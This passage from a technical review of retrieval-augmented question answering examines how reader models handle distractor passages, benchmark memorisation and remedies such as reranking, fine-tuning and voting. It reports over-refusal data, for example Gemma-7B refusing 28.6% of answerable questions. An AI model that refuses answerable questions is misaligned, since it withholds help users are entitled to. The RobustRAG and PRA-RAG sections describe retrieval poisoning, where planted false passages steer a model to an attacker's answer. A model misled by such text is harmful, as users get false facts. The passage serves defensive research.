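| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.563 | 0.363 | 0.567 | 0.498 |
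| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 | 0.542 |

Documents were the weakest point for seven of the nine readers, but Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini did worst on real search results. The abstract, however, describes documents as consistently the weakest point. Scores were highest on the financial reports and lowest on the economic surveys, and single-fact questions were generally easier than those that needed several facts.

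The middle column combines results for back-translated passages with results for passages that lack the answer. A reader that had no prior knowledge, answered correctly from every back-translated passage and never abstained when the answer was missing would score 0.5. The scores range from 0.36 to 0.51, which would fit readers that seldom abstain, although other combinations of behaviour would give the same scores.

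The grading could also inflate the scores. If an answer doesn't match the reference as text, the software still accepts it when the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.9. Since changing a number barely changes an embedding, a full sentence with $388 million might be accepted in place of one with $412 million.

RARE-Set is useful for checking whether a reader model reports when a passage lacks the answer, as can happen on the web when a page is parsed badly. Its material is time-sensitive, but it doesn't deliberately test outdated pages, since none of its changes replaces a document with an older version.

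### Search agents and frozen collections

A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again, sometimes more than 20 times for one question. Tests on the live web are hard to repeat because the pages and the search engine keep changing. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, therefore built a fixed collection for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require long searches:

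1. OpenAI's o3 model searched the web for pages that support each part of a question and its answer.
2. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking those pages and finding replacements. Of the original questions, 830 survived.
3. To find hard negatives, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and the team collected up to 100 Google results for each.

The collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents and 76 negatives per question. These negatives are closer than random Wikipedia passages to what an agent finds on the web, because a commercial search engine ranked them highly for parts of the question. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25 and 70.1% with a strong embedding model. GPT-4.1 improved from 14.6% to 35.4% with the same change. It reached 93.5% when it received all the evidence documents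 and no distractors, so it had much more trouble finding the evidence than reading it.

Chen and colleagues checked whether 100,000 documents are enough by adding millions of educational web pages. They describe the result as roughly ten times larger, but their counts give 9.8 million documents, almost 98 times the original. Accuracy is in percent:

| Agent | Search method | Original collection | Enlarged collection |
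|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | BM25 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Embedding model | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| Search-R1 | BM25 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Search-R1 | Embedding model | 10.4 | 8.3 |

BM25 improved, which Chen and colleagues attribute to better estimates of how rare each word is. They conclude that the larger collection doesn't change the findings. The embedding model stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B and from 6.5 to 3.6 for Search-R1. Both agents also got fewer than 11% of answers right, so the check can't show how a strong agent would perform.

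Other researchers have since changed the collection. *RIVO* (2026) adds newly verified evidence and more hard negatives, for a total of 130,401 documents. *CORE* (2026) uses a version that moves the questions to ClimbMix, a web collection of 553 million documents that was not built for these questions. That version keeps only questions for which ClimbMix supports every step of the reasoning. This avoids a weakness of the original collection, whose pages all came from searches for parts of the questions.

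An agent can also do well on these collections by remembering answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on BrowseComp-Plus with no tools, and on average they answered 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. After the paper removed all the evidence from the collection, leaving only hard negatives and irrelevant pages, agents that searched it averaged 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 dropped the most, from 44.5% to 8.0%.

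The paper treats this collapse as a failure, which is fair when an agent had the right answer and abandoned it. But these scores count only correct answers, so an agent that found no support and rightly declined to guess would also count as a failure.

The same team then wrote 335 new questions that depend on facts from the preceding 90 days. Without tools, all eleven models scored below 2%. With live web search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points lower than on the original BrowseComp. People solved about 30% of both sets, so the new questions don't seem to be harder to answer by searching. Most of the gap probably comes from what the models already knew.

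The paper also argues that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance on live search, but its evidence is weak. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new questions is fairly high, at 0.74, and one model causes most of the disagreement. DeepSeek v3.2 ranked last of eleven on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.92.

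### From a test score to live use

A hard negative lowers a reader's score only when it reaches the reader. One hard distractor lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 6.7 points, and such passages reached the reader on about 60% of questions in Cuconasu and colleagues' searches. Together, these figures would give an average loss of about 4 points. This estimate is crude because both figures come from a Wikipedia collection and the calculation assumes that the gold passage is always present. Neither figure is known for the live web, where the loss could be larger or smaller.

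Rankings of systems probably carry over to the open web better than the sizes of the gaps between them. The embedding model beat BM25 in both of Chen and colleagues' collections, and most models kept roughly the same rank on *LiveBrowseComp*'s new questions. Whether search helps is harder to predict. It helped GPT-5 and hurt DeepSeek-R1 on the same SealQA questions, and it helped on the PolitiFact claims but hurt in RAGuard.

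Most tests also treat each distractor as a separate mistake, but errors on the web tend to come in groups. Suppose that each of five pages has a 20% chance of giving the wrong figure for Brindle, that all the wrong pages give the same figure, and that the reader picks the majority answer. If the pages' errors are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. If three of the five pages copied a single source, the majority is wrong whenever that source is, which is 20% of the time. The model's memory may not be an independent check either, since the model could have learned the same wrong figure from the same pages.

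In live use, nobody has marked the gold document, and there may not be one. A reader that does well in a test may depend on the guarantee that one of the documents is right. Nor can anyone calculate the retriever's recall on live questions without first finding out the answers. For this reason, a tester should build at least one test set from real use:

1. Sample a few hundred questions from the system's logs.
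2. Save the pages that the search returned for each question, with the date, so that the test is repeatable.
3. Have people find the answers in primary sources, such as Brindle's own filings, without looking at the saved pages.
4. Label each saved page as right, wrong, outdated or lacking an answer, and note which pages share wording or cite the same source.
5. Run the reader with the saved pages and with no documents, and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

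The labels show how often each kind of wrong source occurs, which a set of selected hard negatives can't show. The web will have changed within a few months, so the tester should draw a new sample then and keep the old one. If the same system scores lower on the new sample, the questions or the web have changed. If a new version of the system scores lower than the previous version on the old sample, the new version is the cause.

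## Making a system withstand wrong sources

An engineer whose system gives too many wrong answers should usually start by changing the documents passed to the reader model. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, and a bad change is easy to undo. Retraining the reader requires training data and a model with open weights, and having it answer from each passage separately multiplies the number of model calls.

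### How many documents to pass on

A small k may leave out page 40, and a large k lets in the chairman's letter. Because questions differ in how much evidence they need, Iratni and colleagues tried to predict k from the question. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to tell whether a question needs two, three or four documents, and it was right 87.3% of the time. The reader, Flan-T5-XL, then got that many of the top results instead of always getting five. In another version, Mistral Nemo, a larger model, picked the predicted number of passages out of the top five. Exact-match accuracy is in percent:

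| What the reader gets | MuSiQue | MultihopRAG | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top five | 17.7 | 60.1 | 48.8 |
| The top k, with k predicted | 16.2 | 61.9 | 48.6 |
| k of the top five, picked by Mistral Nemo | 19.9 | 62.5 | 52.9 |

Predicting only the number of documents lowered accuracy on MuSiQue and hardly changed it on 2WikiMultihopQA. The classifier's mistakes weren't the main reason, because with an embedding model as the retriever, even using the correct number for every MuSiQue question gave 12.8% accuracy, against 14.1% for always using five documents. If a question needs two documents and one of them ranks fourth, keeping only the top two leaves it out. In a test where the retriever never missed a needed document, the correct number gave 56.4% and the best fixed number, four, gave 52.3%, so varying the number of documents helps only when the ranking is already good.

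Letting a model pick the passages raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points on all three sets and took one extra model call per question. When Mistral Nemo also decided how many to keep, accuracy on MuSiQue fell to 17.1%, slightly lower than with a fixed five passages. The model that picked the passages was much larger than the reader, so a stronger reader might gain less. Every question also needed at least two documents, which isn't true of most search logs. For most systems, running the saved test questions at a few fixed values of k is a better first step than training a classifier.

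### Judging each document before answering

Picking passages well matters more than counting them, and in November 2026 Lee, Eo and colleagues measured how much picking is worth paying for. They gave five open models the same candidate documents and the same five places in the prompt, and changed only how the system filled those places. In the simplest scheme, the model scores each candidate from 0 (irrelevant) to 5 (directly answers the question), and the five highest scores go to the reader. With N candidates, that takes N extra calls. A costlier scheme asks about each document's general quality three times and averages the scores. These are average accuracies over the five models, in percent:

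| Question set | No judging | One relevance score | Three quality scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFLICTS | 65.4 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| RAMDocs | 17.3 | 18.4 | 18.0 |
| Natural Questions | 34.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 |

One pass gained 1 to 3 points. The three quality scores did slightly better on Natural Questions, but not because of repetition, since a single quality score did at least as well as three for both models that Lee, Eo and colleagues checked. Extra calls that compared the documents for consistency and conflicts also gave no reliable gain. These tests used short questions, at most twenty candidates and models of up to 70 billion parameters, and did not include systems in which several agents debate the evidence.

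The gain from relevance scoring depends on how many documents the system has to leave out. On CONFLICTS, where questions have about nine candidate documents, scoring raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 11.4 points when three documents fitted in the prompt, but by only 2.1 points when ten did, since almost nothing had to be excluded. Mistral-7B gained 7.6 points with three documents but lost 2.1 with five, so even one scoring pass can lower accuracy.

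A reranker may do the same job as relevance scoring without any language-model calls. With Mistral-7B as the reader, the BGE reranker scored 4.2 points higher than relevance scoring on CONFLICTS, 2.4 higher on Natural Questions and 0.2 lower on RAMDocs. A system that already reranks probably has most of the gain that relevance scoring would bring.

Relevance scoring leaves a model much less accurate when the wrong passages contain false statements than when they are off-topic. Lee, Eo and colleagues took 500 trivia questions, each with up to five passages of real evidence, and added five wrong passages to each. When the wrong passages came from other questions, scoring raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 71.4% to 78.2%. When a model had written them to support a plausible wrong answer, scoring raised it from 41.6% to 47.8%, which is still 30 points below the accuracy with off-topic passages.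 A blog post that wrongly gives Brindle's 2023 revenue as $421 million is relevant to the question, so it deserves a 5. Scoring passages for quality instead of relevance raised accuracy with the false passages somewhat further, to 51.4%.

### Filtering inside the reader

A reader with open weights can also learn to give wrong passages less influence. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, keep the retrieved text out of the prompt altogether:

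1. A small encoder turns every token of the top three chunks into a vector.
2. A gate gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, γ = σ(W · [c; h] + a). Here c is the token's vector, h is the reader's internal state after the question, W and a come from training, and σ squeezes the result into that range.
3. A second learned weight adjusts for the token's position, since higher-ranked chunks tend to be more useful.
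4. The system adds up the weighted vectors and adds the total to the reader's internal state in a late layer.

Training changes the encoder and the gates but not the language model. After training on each question set in turn, ReFilter averaged 36.9 on F1 (word overlap with the correct answer) with Llama-3-8B as the reader, while ordinary retrieval with the text in the prompt averaged 30.3. With Qwen2.5-14B, ReFilter averaged 37.1 and ordinary retrieval 34.3. After training on general data, which is closer to how most companies would use it, ReFilter averaged 33.3 with Llama and 34.2 with Qwen, so the larger model gained nothing over ordinary retrieval. Chen and colleagues report that ReFilter had the best average in that setting too, but they compared it only with other methods that need training.

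ReFilter was slower than ordinary retrieval on a single question (280 versus 212 milliseconds) but faster in batches of 64 (129 versus 159 milliseconds). It also needed 675 MB of stored vectors.

In the noise tests, random medical articles replaced a third or two thirds of the retrieved text, and ReFilter lost less accuracy than the alternatives. The tests provide little evidence about look-alikes, which may even be risky for ReFilter because it passes all the evidence to the reader as one summed vector. A sum that mixes page 40 with the 2022 page may not keep $412 million and $388 million distinct.

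Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, left the text in the prompt and retrained selected parts of the reader. Using about 400 questions, they measured which of the network's units (neurons) contributed most when the model read relevant documents and which contributed most when it read irrelevant ones. They kept 100 neurons of each kind, plus 30 that mattered for both. In the first stage of training, the model saw irrelevant documents and learned to stop without answering, and only the neurons tied to irrelevant text changed. In the second, it saw mixed documents and learned to summarize the useful evidence, and the three layers with the most noise-related neurons also changed.

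Training raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on seven question sets from 60.1% to 66.3%, and adding a reranker raised it to 69.5%. Without this training, the reranker did not help (59.7%), so training and reranking seem to work better together. The gains for other reader models ranged from 1.5 points for Mistral-7B to 5.7 for Llama-2-13B.

The neuron search may matter less than the paper's title suggests. Leaving out the neuron updates in the second stage lowered the average on five sets only from 68.5% to 68.2%. The search also chose which layers to retrain, and randomly chosen layers gave 63.7%. But the noise-related neurons were concentrated in layers 29 to 31, the last three in Llama-3-8B, so an engineer could probably have retrained those layers without the search.

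### Fine-tuning on hard distractors

A simpler way to retrain the reader is to show it the passages that fool it. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on 800 Natural Questions examples, each with five passages, and compared ordinary search results with passages chosen for their distracting effect. Half of the hard examples had one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones, and the other half had only distracting passages. These are the 8B model's accuracies, in percent, split by whether any passage contained the answer:

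| Training passages | Natural Questions, answer present | Natural Questions, answer absent | TriviaQA, answer present | TriviaQA, answer absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 56.7 | 12.8 | 86.4 | 39.8 |
| Reranked search results | 63.2 | 19.9 | 87.5 | 58.4 |
| Hard distractors | 59.8 | 32.0 | 87.0 | 68.9 |

Training on hard distractors helped most when no passage contained the answer. When a passage did contain it, the 8B model scored 3.4 points lower on Natural Questions than after training on reranked results, though still 3.1 points higher than before any training. Across all the Natural Questions tests, training on hard distractors raised accuracy by 9.1 points, compared with 6.7 for training on reranked results.

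The large gains came from the model's memory. If no passage contains the answer, the reader can be right only by ignoring the passages and recalling the fact. It learned to do that because the training target was always the correct answer, even when the passages didn't support it. This helps with trivia, but for facts the model has never seen, such as Brindle's revenue, the same training teaches it to guess. A team with private documents should instead train the reader to abstain when the passages don't support the answer, and then check that it hasn't become too cautious on other questions.

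This takes little work by the standards of model training, since 800 questions are enough, but it still requires collecting or generating the passages and checking them for false negatives. If the training target is a refusal, a false negative does more damage than in an ordinary test, because the model would learn to refuse even when the passages contain the answer.

### Whether elaborate training still pays

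*Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training*, compared eight ways of training a reader. Some differed only in which document accompanied each training question. Others added a penalty when performance varied between good and bad documents. In testing, every reader received its top five search results.

For Llama-2-7B, average exact-match accuracy over four question sets ranged from 35.6% to 46.7% depending on the method. For Llama-3-8B, it ranged from 41.4% to 49.2%. The gap between the best and worst methods therefore shrank from 11.1 points to 7.8. One of the two penalties, called IRM, gave the best result for the older model, but for the newer one, simply training with the top search result beat both. Among models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, those up to 3 billion did best when trained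 with the gold document. Larger ones did better with a document drawn at random from the question's own search results. (These are related passages, and so not random distractors in the usual sense.)

The choice of training recipe mattered less for the newer model, Llama-3-8B, but training with randomly drawn search results still raised its score from 34.8% to 48.3%. Some of that gain probably comes from answer format, since exact match counts a correct answer in a full sentence as wrong.

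Results on newer models fit this reading fairly well. In Lee, Kim and colleagues' tests, two-stage training added 2.8 points for Qwen3-8B, about half of what it added for the older Llama models. *TRIO* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. It trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one to write search queries, one to judge whether the evidence was sufficient and one to answer. Together they averaged 42.9% on five question sets, against 22.4% for the untrained model and 26.1% for the much larger Qwen3-30B. But the trained system could search repeatedly, while the untrained models searched once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from handling distractors better. Search-R1, another trained system that searches repeatedly, reached 40.3%.

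Some fine-tuning looks worthwhile for open models of up to about 14 billion parameters, and it makes sense to try the plain recipe before an elaborate one. None of these studies trained a current frontier model. They also tested mostly ordinary search results, so they can't show that larger models are no longer misled by well-made hard negatives like those in NoisyBench.

### Letting each passage vote

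When the remaining errors come from false passages, the system can keep any one passage from influencing how the reader treats the rest. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the reader answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. In its simplest form, the combination is a vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages for Brindle's 2023 revenue:

| Answer from the passage alone | Votes at first | Votes after two sites copy the blog post |
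|---|---|---|
| $412 million (page 40 and the 2024 report) | 2 | 2 |
| $421 million (the blog post) | 1 | 3 |
| $388 million (the 2022 report) | 1 | 1 |
| No answer | 6 | 4 |
| Winner | $412 million | $421 million |

At first, the right answer wins by two votes to one. Then two sites reprint the blog post, and the copies replace two passages that had no answer. The wrong figure now wins by three votes to two, although page 40 hasn't changed and nobody has produced any new evidence.

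Giving each group of near-copies one vote makes the correct answer win again, as long as the system detects the copies, including reworded ones. Grouping sources by origin would be safer, but page 40 and the 2024 report both come from Brindle, so the three answers would tie with one vote each. To break the tie, the system needs a rule about which sources to trust, such as ranking a company's own filing above a blog.

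Voting has two other weaknesses. It shows the reader each passage alone, and in the MisleadQA experiments, passages about the wrong year misled readers most when shown alone. It also fails on questions whose answer is spread over several documents, such as how much Brindle's revenue grew from 2022 to 2023, unless the system first splits the question into steps.

Lee, Eo and colleagues sampled several answers to one prompt and took the most common, but found no gain. This makes sense because every sample is based on the same passages.

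### What a guarantee covers

A vote supports a simple guarantee. Let a be the number of votes for the right answer and b the number for the most popular wrong one. An attacker who replaces m passages can at worst remove m votes from the right answer and add m to the wrong one, so the right answer still wins if

a − m > b + m, or m < (a − b) / 2

With six votes against one, the system can survive two replaced passages, but with two against one, as in the Brindle example, a single replacement could change its answer. The formula also assumes that the right answer was ahead before any passages were replaced, which no guarantee of this kind can establish.

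Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, wanted a guarantee without a model call for every passage. Their method works on embeddings:

1. Retrieve slightly more passages than needed, for example ten, and form every group of three. There are 120.
2. Join the embeddings in each group into one long vector.
3. Find the group whose vector lies closest to the majority of the others, which means that the smallest ball around it holds more than half of all the groups.
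4. Average the embeddings of that group's three passages, with more weight on those closer to the question, and give the result to the reader.

The guarantee requires that most groups contain no bad passage. With K passages, groups of n and ε bad passages, that means

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from K. With ten passages in groups of three, one bad passage leaves 84 clean groups out of 120, which is enough. Two bad passages leave 56, which isn't, and three copies of the blog post leave 35. A simple majority of ten passages could in principle tolerate four bad ones, so working in groups makes the condition stricter.

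When the condition holds, the guarantee limits how far the bad passages can move the averaged embedding, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is right. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions under one attack, the average bound was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Two pages with a cosine similarity of 0.98, like Brindle's 2022 and 2023 pages, are about 11 degrees apart, so an attacker could swap one year's figure for another's without coming near the bound. The guarantee does rule out some larger shifts in meaning, such as a complete reversal.

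The measured protection is better than the guarantee. Tan and colleagues planted false passages in about 20% of the eight results for each question and ran several defences. These are results on Natural Questions, in percent:

| Reader and defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 61 | 26 | 46 |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 67 | 66 | 9 |
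| Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG | 60 | 62 | 1 |
| Vicuna-7B, none | 67 | 31 | 45 |
| Vicuna-7B, RobustRAG | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG | 53 | 49 | 1 |

PRA-RAG almost eliminated the attacker's answers, but RobustRAG was more accurate under attack with Mistral-7B. With Vicuna-7B, both defences lowered accuracy by at least 14 points when there was no attack. RobustRAG took about 27 seconds per question and PRA-RAG about 6. A company that searches only its own filings would have to accept lower accuracy and slower answers all the time to guard against an unlikely attack. The defences look more worthwhile for a tool that searches pages anyone can edit.

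### Ignoring distractors without refusing good questions

Most remedies that change the reader also affect how readily it answers, and models of similar size can differ widely in this. In *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024), Park and Lee told each reader to write "unanswerable" when its five passages lacked the answer. On Natural Questions, Gemma-7B wrote this for 52.4% of the questions whose passages lacked the answer, but also for 28.6% of those whose passages had it. Llama-2-7B wrote it for 2.8% and 0.7% respectively, and invented an answer for 95.8% of the questions it should have refused.

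The passages contained the answer for 68% of questions. Out of 100 questions, Gemma would therefore refuse about 19 that it could have answered and invent about 15 answers. Llama 2 would refuse hardly any and invent about 31. Park and Lee searched for the answer string to decide which questions were answerable, so the passages may have supported some of the invented answers in different wording. Both models are old, but GPT-4o mini, the newest in the study, recognised only 44.1% of the unanswerable questions.

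When Lee, Kim and colleagues trained their reader only to stop when the documents were irrelevant, it averaged 61.2%, below the untrained model's 62.1%. The gain came from training it to extract evidence from mixed documents.

Putting a number on the cost of a wrong answer gives a cut-off for answering. Count a right answer as worth 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −c. If the reader is right with probability p, answering beats refusing when

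p − c × (1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong revenue figure does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the reader should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. This rule requires a trustworthy estimate of that probability, and a model's own confidence is a poor one. Ding and colleagues measured the average probability that models gave to the words of their answers on HotpotQA. Llama 2 was more confident when it was wrong (95.8%) than when it was right (93.8%). Llama 3 did better, with 91.3% when wrong and 97.5% when right, but an 80% threshold would still let nearly every answer through. An engineer has to set the threshold using questions with known answers, and set it again after changing the retriever or the reader.

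### Choosing a remedy from the failure

The right remedy depends on where the system goes wrong, and four steps will usually show this:

1. Take about a hundred failed questions from the saved test set and find the gold document's rank in the retriever's results.
2. Give the reader the gold document alone.
3. If the reader now succeeds, put the other passages back one at a time until the answer changes, and read the passage that changed it.
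4. Apply the remedy for the most common failure, then rerun the whole test set, including the questions that the system used to get right.

| What the failed questions show | Remedy to try first | What may get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Page 40 isn't in the top 50 | Filter by company and year, or train the retriever on filtered look-alikes | Results on other kinds of page |
| Page 40 is in the top 50 but not in the prompt | A reranker or one relevance pass | Response time |
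| Near-copies fill the prompt | Remove them, or select for diversity | Questions that need two similar pages |
| True but unhelpful pages mislead the reader | Pass on fewer pages after judging them, then fine-tune on hard distractors | Questions that need several documents |
| A false page beats page 40 | Rank sources by trust, or vote after removing copies | Accuracy when no page is false |
| No page has the answer, and the reader gives one anyway | A stricter instruction, then training to abstain | Refusals when page 40 is there |
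| The reader refuses with page 40 in the prompt | A looser instruction | Invented answers when page 40 is missing |
| The reader fails with page 40 alone | A better reader or parser | Cost |

In Brindle's case, the 2022 page is the most likely to cause a wrong answer, and the best remedy may be a filter that needs no model. If the index records each page's company and year, the system can drop reports for the wrong year before ranking. It should still keep the 2024 report, which repeats the 2023 figure.
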